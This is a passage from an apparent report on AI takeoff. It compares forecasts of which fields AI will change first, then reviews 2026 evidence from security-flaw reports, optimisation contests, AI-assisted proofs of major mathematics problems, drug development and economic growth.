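In *AI 2027*, AI research changes first and everything else follows within about a year. Paleka expects a similar order because of AI companies' priorities. They are always pushing to automate their own research, so he expects that work to change fairly steadily. They would give other intellectual work little attention until AI research is automated, and could then turn to it with far better tools, so a teacher or novelist would experience automation more abruptly than an AI researcher. For a year or two beforehand, public models would be much worse at unrelated tasks than they could be, because the most talented people would be working on abilities that speed up research.

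Paleka argues that between about 2019 and 2023, training on more of the internet improved AI at almost everything, whether or not developers intended it to. Since then, developers have trained AI on chosen data and practice tasks, so gains are more specialised. He expects some broader gains from reinforcement learning, but thinks the remaining abilities have less in common with one another, so he doesn't rely on progress in one spreading to others.

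Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* predicts the opposite order, with AI automating a large share of ordinary jobs before it causes a boom in science. It gives two reasons.

Research is a small part of the economy. Epoch AI estimates that private and public research produced about a fifth of the growth in American labour productivity since 1988. Much of the rest came from more equipment, better management and learning on the job. America also spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour, so a business selling AI has far more ordinary work than research to replace.

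Research requires more than abstract reasoning. Epoch AI looked at 14 tasks that medical scientists do, such as preparing tissue samples, handling toxic materials and writing articles, and judged that reasoning alone would be enough for six of them, including only one of the five most important. By the time AI could do the other tasks, it could also do most other jobs.

The figures on spending show where most of the money from AI might come from, but they are a weaker guide to what AI companies will automate first, because a company may gain more from speeding up its own research than from entering a much larger market. Epoch AI argues, however, that automating AI research alone probably wouldn't speed up progress for long, because researchers need chips for experiments. If researchers and chips were as hard to substitute for each other as labour and equipment are in American manufacturing,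 a software-driven acceleration would fade before efficiency had risen tenfold.

AI is already transforming mathematics while people still do most ordinary work, which counts against a strict version of the order Epoch AI expects. Epoch AI's argument is more convincing for medicine and other experimental sciences.

### Forethought's three paths

Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) looks at the order of changes in society as well as in fields of research. It describes three possible paths:

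- In a "silent intelligence explosion", AI has modest effects until a breakthrough suddenly produces superintelligence. Governments and other institutions still look much as they do today.
- In a "turbocharged economy", increasingly capable AI speeds up many industries and kinds of research, though people remain necessary. The intelligence explosion comes later, after society has had some practice with AI agents of roughly human ability.
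- In "epistemics first", AI initially changes how people find information, make decisions and coordinate. This could help society handle later changes, or leave more people misled.

Forethought thinks people give the silent path too much attention, partly because it is easier to imagine than a world AI has already changed. It points out that today's systems seem close to being useful enough for other transformations and that technology rarely makes large jumps. It concedes that slow adoption could delay the effects, but people can take up a technology quickly once it is good enough.

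The order also depends on choices. Forethought lists deliberate effort among the factors that determine it, along with technical requirements, investment and the time needed for adoption. People can therefore act on a forecast of the order and change the outcome. For example, if better forecasting tools would help people manage superintelligence, funders could pay for those tools now.

### Three kinds of intelligence explosion

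Forethought also divides an intelligence explosion into three kinds, according to how much of the production of AI it speeds up. Each kind adds something to the one before:

| Kind of explosion | What AI improves | Main delay | Work that changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Algorithms and training data | Running experiments and training models | Research inside AI companies |
| Chip technology | Software, plus the design of chips | Designing and manufacturing new chips | Semiconductor research and engineering |
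| Whole industrial base | All of this, plus how many chips the world can produce | Building factories, machinery and power stations | Construction, mining, energy and manufacturing |

The feedback loops would take off in order of their delays, shortest first. The industrial explosion would therefore come last, even though Forethought considers that loop the most likely to sustain itself.

80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* reports that in March 2025 Davidson thought AI would most likely fit three years of progress into one year, and possibly as many as ten. Each year, better algorithms have more than tripled the number of AI models that a given stock of chips can run. Without any new chips, three years of tripling would turn 10 million digital workers into 270 million, and they would also be more capable.

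If the software explosion never starts, or stops early, further acceleration will require changes in factories and power supplies. Events would then look more like Epoch AI's forecast, in which AI visibly changes ordinary industries before the most powerful systems arrive. If the software explosion goes far first, those industries may change only after AI has far surpassed people.

### A century of progress in a decade

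Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a well-known forecast for biology in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He based it on the "marginal returns to intelligence," or how much more a field would achieve if it had more intelligence and everything else stayed the same. Just as an air force without planes gains little from more pilots, a very intelligent AI might gain little from more thought if it needs data nobody has collected or has to wait for cells to grow. Human laws and the laws of physics can also limit it.

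Amodei expected these limits to constrain AI heavily at first and less later, as it found ways around them. He forecast that powerful AI could fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) apply the same tenfold speed-up to technology in general, so that a century of progress would take a decade. They expect AI to match human thinking, then cause an explosion of new technology, and then an industrial explosion. They add that some things would speed up more than others. If technology advanced ten times as fast but elections kept their current schedule, a government would have to deal with 40 years' worth of new inventions in a four-year term.

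By the weak-link formula, AI can make research ten times faster only if it speeds up at least 90% of the process, measured by time and including the wait for results. But AI can reduce that wait without making any experiment faster, by choosing better experiments. Suppose one in ten candidate drugs works and a laboratory tests one a year. It will need ten years on average to find a drug that works. If AI chooses candidates so well that half of them work, the average falls to two years.

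This gives a fivefold speed-up without shortening any test. It doesn't reach tenfold, and even perfect choices would leave one test that takes a year. Amodei's forecast for biology therefore seems possible where researchers waste most of their time on failures, and much less likely where a single necessary trial takes many years.

### Does skill in mathematics and coding transfer?

All of these sequences depend on how much AI's skill in one field helps it in the next. In Overcoming Bias, Hanson asks which of two countries AI resembles. The first trains its students in mathematics and then assigns the best of them to its most important jobs. It might do well, because people who are good at mathematics tend to learn other hard things well. The second only sells mathematical advice to the rest of the world, and it would stay poor because few customers want that advice.

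Hanson's answer depends on what makes some people smarter than others. They might have a few general methods that help them learn anything, or they might have brains that are better at applying the same many specific methods that everyone inherits from their culture. Hanson thinks the second explanation is more likely. If he is right, becoming superhuman at mathematics would not help an AI learn to run a hospital or a factory much faster. Even if AI improved itself explosively in mathematics and coding, the effects would then take decades to spread through the economy.

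He also sees little sign of a large effect in software. If AI had made programmers much more productive, he argues, the total wages paid to programmers should have risen noticeably. But this depends on how much more software customers want. If programmers became twice as productive and customers wanted only 50% more software, employers would need a quarter fewer programmers. One reader added that companies had known about the benefits of coding agents for about a year at most, and hadn't yet completed a round of annual reviews and hiring plans. Another thought people were causing the delay, because colleagues might reject an AI's rewrite of a program, even if it ran three times as fast, if they had to understand and trust it first.

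Those replies help explain why the economy has changed slowly so far, but they don't show that skills transfer. Patel's argument about AI research is a better answer. If AI becomes as good as the best humans at improving AI, it can develop better ways to learn medicine or management and build training for each, so its mathematical skill doesn't have to transfer to them directly. Patel, quoted in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, expects automated engineers to build tens of thousands of times more practice environments than exist today. Even if Hanson is right that competence consists of many separate skills, AI could acquire them quickly by working on all of them at once.

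This answer assumes that automated engineers can create realistic training for jobs they have never seen. ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, quotes Tom Reed, who argues that the data needed for most fields outside coding will become available only when businesses use AI throughout the economy. An engineer can check a program on a computer, but finding out whether a new way of managing nurses works requires trying it in hospitals and seeing what happens to the patients.

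ronbodkin has modelled how much difference this sort of problem makes within AI research. The model distinguishes two kinds of judgement. One concerns whether a gain in a small experiment will persist in a large model, which developers can measure. The other concerns whether a gain in measured performance is useful in practice, which is much harder to check. If both kinds of judgement improve equally fast, AI surpasses top experts in June 2027. If the harder kind improves at only a sixth of the rate, the date moves to February 2029.

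A delay of 20 months is small for such a large handicap, mainly because progress accelerates throughout the model. But the model assumes that the harder kind of judgement keeps improving as research speeds up. If that judgement depends on data from hospitals and factories, it may improve no faster than those institutions produce results. The model is therefore a good argument against the claim that hard-to-check work will stop an acceleration in AI research, but a weaker one against Hanson's claim about the rest of the economy.

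AI became good at theoretical physics soon after mathematics, which is some evidence of transfer. But the two fields share many methods, and companies may also have trained their models on physics. Rapid progress in a distant field that developers had neglected would be much stronger evidence against Hanson's view.

### How far apart the fields would be

Even if AI surpassed people in every field on the same day, the results would arrive at different times. In this invented example, each project originally took ten years, and AI makes the thinking 100 times faster without shortening anything else:

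| Project | Share of the time spent thinking | Time with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Proving a difficult theorem | 99% | About 10 weeks |
| Developing a battery material | 70% | 3.1 years |
| Developing a drug | 40% | 6 years |
| Building a particle accelerator and analysing its first results | 20% | 8 years |

The predicted date for AI to master a field can therefore be much earlier than the predicted date for the field to change. The Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk Says AI Could Master Every Field By 2028* contrasts Musk's claim that AI will "beat all fields" by the end of 2027 or 2028 with AI researcher François Chollet's 2021 prediction that the sciences would become branches of computer science over 10 to 20 years. Both could be right, because Musk was predicting what AI will be able to do and Chollet was predicting how scientists will work. Musk's record is poor, though, since in 2024 he predicted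 AI smarter than any individual human by the end of 2025.

In a slow takeoff, AI's abilities spread across fields over several years, about three in Davidson's forecast. In the earlier version of his model, published by Open Philanthropy, his best guess was that going from 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them would take about 10,000 times as much computing power, adjusted for better software. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that computing power, adjusted in this way, has been growing roughly tenfold a year. At that rate, the increase would take four years even without a further speed-up from AI. Software and office work would have time to change before AI mastered the last fields, and their profits could pay for laboratories and robots.

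Genewein and colleagues think society may go through a series of transformations across science and technology, rather than the single one many people imagine will come with AGI. Falling costs could produce some of them even without more capable AI. By a conservative estimate, the computing cost of a given task falls fourfold a year, so a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. Fields with small budgets could then use abilities that only the richest companies can afford now.

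In a fast takeoff, a long time passes before most fields change, and then they change in very quick succession. thezvi sees a substantial chance that AI able to automate AI research will arrive in 2027, perhaps along with AI that can do all digital tasks. Patel expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030, soon after it automates AI research. Results in the experimental sciences would still come later, unless superintelligent AI found ways to avoid most of the wait for experiments.

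On the gradual-diffusion view, the last fields could change decades after the first, because each has its own equipment, rules and habits to replace. A short lag between mathematics and theoretical physics would be weak evidence on this, since both consist mostly of thought. A large acceleration in drug development or materials science would be more informative. It would favour a slow takeoff if it came years before AI could do most other work, and a fast one if it came only after AI had automated its own research and within a year or two of similar accelerations in several other experimental fields.

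## The record so far in computer security, mathematics and biology

AI now makes discoveries regularly, but people may have been about to make some of them anyway. METR's *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?* (Cunningham and Rush, 2026), published in August, therefore looked at the total rate of discovery. It found that reports of security flaws had accelerated sharply and that mathematical results had probably accelerated somewhat. It found no clear change in optimisation, the search for faster or more efficient algorithms. Mathematics has since produced far more important results than any in the study. Biology, which the study doesn't cover, has changed much less visibly.

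### How METR looked for an acceleration

METR collected all the public series of dated discoveries it could find and looked for a change in slope around January 2026, when it thought AI's effects might become visible. It counted every discovery, whether or not anyone credited AI. The importance of an announced AI discovery is hard to judge, and people who use AI to work faster don't always mention it. Counting every discovery includes both the announced AI discoveries and the ones AI helped with but wasn't credited for.

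The method is simple and fairly weak, and METR describes its findings as very loose observations. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and METR expects that some mistakes remain despite its checks. A steeper slope doesn't show that AI caused the change, and public records leave out discoveries that AI companies keep to themselves.

### Security flaws

The clearest acceleration is in reports of flaws that attackers could exploit. The table scales the 2026 figures to a full year to compare them with 2025:

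| Software | Flaws in 2025 | Flaws in 2026 | Yearly rate compared with 2025 | 2026 flaws credited to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL, which transfers data between computers | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8 times | 15 |
| OpenSSL, which encrypts internet traffic | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 11 times | 18, and possibly 9 more |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8 times | 37 |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5 times | 26 |

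The increase extends beyond a few projects. By early August, the US government's database of flaws in all software had as many entries for 2026 as for all of 2025, so entries were being added at about 1.7 times 2025's rate.

It is less clear how much of this is due to AI. Without the 15 flaws credited to AI, cURL would still have had 21 in under six months, nearly five times its 2025 rate. Some of the people who found those 21 may have used AI without saying so. Others may have been searching harder, and METR suggests that fear of AI-equipped attackers could have increased spending on traditional methods too. Anthropic alone has offered up to $100 million worth of access to its Mythos Preview model for finding and fixing flaws.

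The new flaws aren't all trivial. In cURL, 7 of the 9 flaws in 2025 were low-severity, compared with 22 of the 36 in 2026. However, 12 of the 15 credited to AI were low-severity, and the more serious categories have generally grown more slowly.

Attacks have increased much less than discoveries of security flaws. The company VulnCheck counted 45% more newly reported flaws in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, but only 10% more flaws that attackers were known to have used. Attackers can take months or years to exploit a flaw, so the second figure may still catch up.

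The acceleration could also be temporary. Old software contains many flaws that nobody has found, and a better search tool can find them quickly. If programmers then add new flaws at the usual rate, the rate of discovery will fall again even if the tool keeps improving.

### Optimisation

METR tracked seven optimisation problems and found no acceleration comparable to that in security or mathematics:

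| Problem | Record |
|---|---|
| Training a small language model (NanoGPT) | About 700 times less training time than in 2019. AI has made five contributions, a fairly small share of the gain. |
| Training an image classifier (CIFAR-10) | An AI system cut the record of 2.59 seconds by about 23%, which is not unusually large for this contest. |
| Compressing a fixed sample of Wikipedia | No new record since October 2023 |
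| Gurobi, a commercial program for planning and scheduling problems | Yearly gains in speed of 13%, 8.6%, 13.1% and 0.6% from 2022 to 2025 |
| A public library of similar planning problems | Most improved solutions came in late 2019 and early 2020 |
| Stockfish, a chess program | About 50 rating points a year since 2013 |
| Theoretical cost of multiplying large matrices | An exponent of 2.8074 in 1969, 2.3755 in 1990 and 2.3713 in 2024, all from human proofs |

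This result should surprise anyone who expects AI to first transform the fields where work is easy to check. A computer can time a program even more easily than it can check a proof. A software intelligence explosion would also consist of better algorithms, so a fast takeoff should start in algorithm design.

However, the test is weaker than it looks from the seven flat lines. The Gurobi figures stop in 2025 and the last matrix record dates from 2024, so neither can show what AI did in 2026. Progress on NanoGPT sped up in September 2025 after eight slow months, and METR thinks people may have used AI without reporting it.

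AI companies may also be keeping their best discoveries secret. The few they have announced vary in importance. In May 2025 Google DeepMind reported that its AlphaEvolve system had made one operation in training its Gemini models 23% faster. This shortened training by only 1%, so the operation must have taken only about 5% of training time. OpenAI later said one of its models had helped make text generation more than 15% more efficient. The public record is good evidence that AI hasn't transformed open contests, but it is weak evidence about research inside the companies, where METR later estimated a doubling at Anthropic.

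### Mathematics up to August 2026

The number of new mathematics papers has risen quickly. On arXiv, a site where researchers post papers before publication, submissions in combinatorics rose from 377 in January 2026 to 743 in July, according to METR. The monthly average in 2025 was 368. More papers don't necessarily mean more discoveries, so METR also looked at lists of open problems that mathematicians had compiled in advance.

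The British mathematician Ben Green keeps a list of 100 problems. Mathematicians solved 13 of them between 2019 and 2025, a little under two a year. By August 2026, two more had been solved, along with half of a third. AI was involved in one of the two full solutions and in the partial one. Counting the half as a whole, that makes three solutions in seven or eight months. At the old rate, three or more would happen by chance about one time in nine, so this is only slight evidence of acceleration.

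The record is similar on other lists of open problems. Working with Claude, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a claim about which polynomial functions can be reversed. This settled one of the 18 problems Stephen Smale set in 1998. But AI had solved none of 78 listed problems in computational geometry. People had solved 17 of those, including 13 by 2010.

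The longest list contains problems posed by Paul Erdős, many of them in number theory and combinatorics. METR reconstructed when they were solved and found more solutions in 2024 and a further increase in 2026, when solutions credited to AI multiplied. METR can't explain the 2024 rise. It dated each solution by the year of the paper cited for it, although Thomas Bloom, who maintains the list, warns against using his records to measure how fast people solve the problems.

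AI's scores on set problems have risen much faster. In July 2025, the best system solved about 5% of FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's collection of research-level problems with known answers. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6%. The comparison isn't exact, because Epoch AI had replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43, but such a large rise can't be mainly due to the correction.

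### From fluids to prime numbers

The most remarkable few months came just after METR's study. On 8 September, OpenAI announced a solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The problem is whether, in these equations, a fluid that starts out moving smoothly must stay smooth or can reach infinite speed. OpenAI's proof shows that it can reach infinite speed if an outside force pushes it, which the official statement of the problem allows.

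According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026), OpenAI had put the model to work on all six unsolved prize problems a week earlier. The effort grew from about 100 AI agents to as many as 10,000, which exchanged 2.7 million messages and used millions of dollars' worth of computing. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said the company hadn't expected the model to solve any of the problems. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) called the result, if it held up, by far the most important proof an AI had found.

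The model's independence is disputed. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had worked on closely related problems with Alpöge for nearly a year, and they had kept drafts in OpenAI's coding tool. Buckmaster said OpenAI began its effort only after hearing about their work, and asked whether the model had learned from the drafts. OpenAI at first said it couldn't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. It later said an internal investigation had confirmed that Buckmaster's prompts couldn't have influenced the system, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, but outsiders can't check this.

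In October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model. Sources differ on how many separate discoveries they contain. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports 706 significant results. According to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Quanta Magazine reports 377, most of them from a single prompt.

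Later that month OpenAI announced three more results. One proved the Kakeya conjecture for any number of dimensions. The conjecture is about how little space a needle needs to turn around in. Another disproved a widely believed limit on how fast algorithms can solve certain problems. The third proved half of another Millennium Prize problem by showing that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound.

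On 20 November Alpöge released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns where a certain function equals zero, which determines how far the number of primes below a given value differs from a standard estimate. It had been open since 1859, and many published results assume it is true. The same day he and Buckmaster posted a paper on a stronger version of the Navier–Stokes result, in which the fluid's speed becomes infinite with no outside force.

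Progress in mathematics in 2026 seemed discontinuous to many people watching it, and it surprised even the well-informed. Understanding AI reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050 as a date for an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Forecasters with strong records had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium Prize problem by the end of the year.

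### How far outsiders have checked the proofs

Most of these proofs rely on Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every logical step. A successful check is strong evidence, but only for the exact statement written in the code. Torres lists four questions that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London says people should ask about any such proof by AI:

- Does the formal statement mean the same as the original problem?
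- Does the code run?
- Does it prove the statement it claims to prove?
- Does it exploit a bug in Lean?

The Riemann proof has passed all four. It is 17 million lines long, yet the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified both the statement and the proof within a day. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that dozens of people compiled the code without finding an error. Andrew Sutherland of MIT confirmed that the proof's main theorems rest only on Lean's standard axioms.

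The checkers also compared the theorem with a definition of the hypothesis already in the library, which ruled out the possibility that someone had replaced the problem with an easier one. Several of the checking programs were independent of Lean's own. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a bug in one program is unlikely to exist in another. Two of the programs have formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect argument, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

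The other results have had less thorough checks, as of late November:

| Result | Outside check | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes with an outside force | A Cambridge-led team thinks the Lean code does solve the problem | A written proof that matches the code |
| OpenAI's October manuscripts | Incomplete: many have not had Buzzard's tests | Outside checks of the rest |
| Yang–Mills theory is sound | Five physicists, whom OpenAI chose, confirmed that the Lean code addresses the right problem | The written proof, which OpenAI has not published |
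| Riemann hypothesis | Lean's developers and users certified it | A proof that people can read |
| Navier–Stokes without an outside force | None complete | A file of numerical data that a key step depends on |

Correct Lean code may not match the written proof published with it, as happened with OpenAI's first Navier–Stokes result. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge compared the Lean code with the accompanying paper and found that they contain different arguments. OpenAI says its models may have found two proofs. If so, the computer has not checked the proof that mathematicians are reading in the paper.

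The Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, said on 11 September that the Navier–Stokes problem had "apparently been settled". On 22 November it still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved. That listing reflects the institute's rules more than doubt about the proof, because the institute considers a solution only after it has been in print for two years and mathematicians generally accept it.

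### Solving problems and advancing mathematics

Mathematicians value famous problems partly because solving them usually requires new ideas, which help with other problems. A proof that nobody understands doesn't yet provide this benefit. Alpöge's work with Claude ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can* reports that he admitted his own summary of some parts "might make zero sense". The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, quoted by Torres, expects extracting the ideas to take years.

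The Yang–Mills proof is a clearer case of a result that changes its field little. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, calls the proof a very important milestone but doubts that it will change how physicists work, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. The theory already made extremely accurate predictions. The proof builds on a programme that Tadeusz Balaban began in the 1980s, and Witten thinks ten people like Balaban would have finished it by the 1990s. He knows of no similar starting point for the other half of the problem, whose solution might explain why quarks bind together, and guesses that it is "pretty far off".

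Witten's comment suggests that AI's advantage so far is largely its ability to sustain difficult work on approaches that people have already found. The Riemann proof partly supports this. Alpöge chose the approach and steered Claude towards a simpler version of the problem that he understood, while Claude supplied key steps near the end. One number theorist says the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. But combining that much existing work may itself be a new idea, and mathematicians can't judge this until they have fully understood the proof.

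AI can also speed up mathematics by finding mistakes. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to identify problems in it. If they are right, AI found problems within hours that a specialist had not found in months of reading the draft.

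Bartosz Naskręcki, a mathematician quoted in METR's study, predicted in August that AI would settle almost all current open questions by the end of 2026, with few people understanding the answers. That timeline now looks far too fast, but the gap he described between answers and human understanding is real. The gap matters to the takeoff debate because mathematics could keep accelerating without human readers if AI can build on its own unread proofs. So far, the public examples mostly show AI building on mathematics that people already understood.

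### Biology: from a computed idea to a tested drug

Biology has no list of open problems with a computer to mark the answers, so progress is easier to judge by following a treatment through development. Paul and colleagues (2010), in *How to improve R&D productivity*, published typical times for each step once researchers have chosen a target, usually a protein involved in the disease:

| Step | Typical time | What AI can shorten |
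|---|---|---|
| Find a molecule that affects the target | 1 year | Most of it |
| Turn it into a promising drug | 1.5 years | Much of it |
| Improve its strength and safety | 2 years | Much of it, though chemists must still make and test molecules |
| Test safety in animals | 1 year | Little |
| Phase 1 trial, mainly for safety in people | 1.5 years | Little |
| Phase 2 trial, for early signs that it works | 2.5 years | Little |
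| Phase 3 trial, in many more patients | 2.5 years | Little |
| Regulatory review | 1.5 years | Mainly paperwork |

The steps add up to 13.5 years, and AI mainly helps with the first 4.5. If AI made those early steps instantaneous and changed nothing else, development would still take nine years, 1.5 times as fast as before.

Rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs, is the best-known example so far. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the target and design the molecule. It had a candidate ready for formal safety testing after about 18 months, roughly three years sooner than usual. In a phase 2 trial published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, 71 patients took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. Lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres in the group on the highest daily dose and fell by 20 in the placebo group. Each group had fewer than 20 people, so this is promising but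 weak evidence that the drug works. If developing a drug takes 13.5 years, saving three would make the whole process about 1.3 times as fast.

AI could help more by choosing drugs that are less likely to fail. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) found that 80–90% of AI-discovered molecules passed phase 1, well above the industry's usual rate. In phase 2, where most drugs turn out not to work, about 40% passed, which is close to normal, though the sample was small. AI therefore seems better at designing safe molecules than at the more expensive problem of predicting which drug targets will lead to a cure.

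These results also come from old technology. A drug with phase 2 results in 2025 was designed around 2020, before ChatGPT existed. Trials won't show what the models of 2026 can do for medicine until around the end of the decade, so a lack of new cures today is almost no evidence about those models' ability.

Basic biology can move faster because it doesn't need trials in patients. On 23 September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system, Reuters reported. Enzymes are proteins that speed up chemical reactions. According to *The New York Times*, a group in Copenhagen says it had already studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. Claude may have saved weeks or months if it only completed the group's work, but it might have saved years if it could have found the system from published data alone. As with Navier–Stokes, the claim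 that AI made the discovery is of little use for estimating a speed-up until someone establishes what the researchers had already told the AI.

There is less evidence that AI speeds up laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), by the research group Active Site, reports a randomised trial with 153 novices. About 5% of those with language models completed the full series of laboratory tasks, compared with about 7% of those who had only the internet. This difference could easily be due to chance, but the low completion rate in both groups suggests that good answers from a model don't guarantee a working experiment. The models are more than a year old, and experienced biologists might use them better.

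### The rest of science

*Where is the acceleration of science?* (Brand, June 2026) looked for AI's effects in every field that uses arXiv. Brand had details of nearly all the site's papers from about the past 20 years and analysed the full text of around 70,000. The main effect he found was an increase in research about AI itself. The number of papers in arXiv's artificial intelligence category had more than quadrupled in recent years, while most other categories had grown only a little faster than before.

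Researchers seem more productive when measured by the number of papers with their names on them, which has risen noticeably among authors who had posted a paper before 2020. But the rise disappears when Brand divides the credit for each paper among its authors. If two people who used to write two papers each now put both their names on all four, each appears to have doubled their output, although together they still produce four papers.

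Papers also don't contain more theorems than before. To find out whether mathematicians were using AI to check their work, Brand had AI agents review 4,800 proofs. Authors who had used a similar AI reviewer should have removed the errors it can find, so the agents' own mistakes matter less here. But the share of proofs with errors was, if anything, higher in 2025 than in earlier years. Some of the errors were simple algebra mistakes. Brand suggests that many researchers still don't check their proofs with AI.

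Brand suggests several reasons why science hasn't accelerated more. Researchers have limited attention for reading what AI produces, and some fields have to wait for physical experiments. He also estimates that his own use of AI would cost more than $1,000 a month at full price, and that developing new science would cost at least ten times as much.

His results are hard to reconcile with an acceleration across science before 2026, but they provide little evidence about what has happened since, because most of his detailed comparisons end in 2025. The number of combinatorics papers doubled between January and July 2026. Counting papers also misses changes in their importance, since a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would add almost nothing to the total.

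### How much untouched tasks limit research

Benjamin Jones offers a way to estimate how much AI could eventually speed up each field. He treats research as a set of tasks, done by people or machines, and assumes that a laboratory divides a fixed budget among them to make the fastest possible progress. How much the slow tasks hold back the rest depends on the field. An earlier study of hundreds of fields found a typical value that makes the slowest tasks dominate, as in the weak-link formula. If AI becomes infinitely good at everything it does, the limit is then:

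maximum speed-up = 1 ÷ (share of research spending on tasks AI leaves untouched)²

The share is squared because AI speeds up research in two ways. Suppose a third of spending goes on tasks that AI makes free and instant. Research becomes 1.5 times as fast because those tasks no longer take any time. The laboratory can then spend the money it saved on the remaining tasks, which makes those 1.5 times as fast too, so research is 2.25 times as fast overall.

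About two thirds of research spending in rich countries goes on people and one third on equipment, materials and buildings, which gives these limits:

| What AI does infinitely well | Spending untouched | Maximum speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Half of what machines and equipment do now | 83% | 1.44 times |
| Everything machines and equipment do now | 67% | 2.25 times |
| All that, plus half of what people do | 33% | 9 times |
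| All that, plus 90% of what people do | 7% | 225 times |

The first row is more realistic than the second, since AI can't replace a telescope or a particle accelerator. To make research ten times as fast, AI has to take over slightly more than half of what people do, however clever it is. The more tasks it takes over beyond that point, the less capable it needs to be. At 60% of people's tasks, machines would have to become about 100 times as productive, but at 80% a tenfold improvement would be enough.

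The record in mathematics fits the model, since thinking is nearly all of the work and AI now does much of it. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, also fits the model. It made one important part of drug design vastly faster, but Jones notes that this alone did little to speed up the whole process. Longer lives would require progress against many diseases at once, because someone cured of cancer can still die of heart disease.

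The model may still overestimate how fast medicine will advance, because it assumes that a laboratory can speed up the remaining tasks by spending more on them. More money can pay for additional trials, but researchers still can't learn in one year whether a drug is safe to take for five years.

### Does the order match?

The record matches the predicted order in broad terms, since security and mathematics have changed visibly and the experimental sciences have not. The finer order is harder to confirm. Reports of security flaws and papers in combinatorics both began to rise quickly in early 2026, so software and mathematics may have accelerated within months of each other. Nobody can tell which came first over such a short gap from records that date a discovery by its publication.

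Optimisation is the main exception, as the public contests show little change. People who expect software to change first would have predicted better algorithms among the earliest results. Either AI companies are keeping the gains private, or AI is better at finding flaws and proofs than at improving programs that experts have already refined for years. A fast takeoff could be starting in private if the first explanation is right, but the second would make one less likely, because AI research depends on the same kind of improvement.

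AI will probably produce new treatments long after it produces new mathematics, whether takeoff is slow or fast. If AI had learned to design perfect drugs on the day Alpöge released his proof, the first of them would reach patients in late 2035, assuming animal tests, three trials and regulatory review took as long as they usually do. New treatments are therefore a poor guide to whether AI's abilities are spreading between fields over years or months. The time researchers take to get from a target to a candidate drug and the number of candidates entering trials would change much sooner. The share of candidates that pass phase 2 would take a few years longer to change, but would be better evidence that AI had learned something about disease as well as chemistry.

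## The record so far in output, revenue and jobs

The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic is growing nearly fivefold a year but equals only about 0.1% of world output. Economic growth looks ordinary. If AI has affected employment, the effect is clearest among workers in their early twenties.

### Growth and the data-centre boom

World output has been growing by roughly 3% a year. *From AI boom to economic bust*, an Oxford academic's opinion column in The Korea Times, puts US growth at about 2%. Amodei has predicted that AI will raise US growth to 10–15%, and Elon Musk expects more than 4% next year.

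Some of today's growth comes from building data centres rather than from using AI. National accounts count a data centre as investment when a company builds it, even if nobody ever uses it. This investment adds to growth only when it rises from one year to the next. Suppose annual spending on data centres rises from $400 billion to $600 billion in an economy of $30 trillion, roughly the size of America's. This adds about 0.7 percentage points to growth, or 0.3 if half the extra money goes on imported chips. If spending stays at $600 billion the next year, it adds nothing to that year's growth, and if it falls back to $400 billion, it reduces growth.

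The benefits of using AI should show up as more output per hour in the industries that buy it. The Korea Times column argues that they will be limited, because manufacturing, law and banking make up only about 20% of the American and British economies. Doubling productivity in those industries would raise total output by 20%. If that happened over ten years, it would add about 1.8 percentage points a year to growth, nearly doubling the current US rate. The column's figures therefore allow for a large effect, though one far short of a takeoff.

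### Revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic

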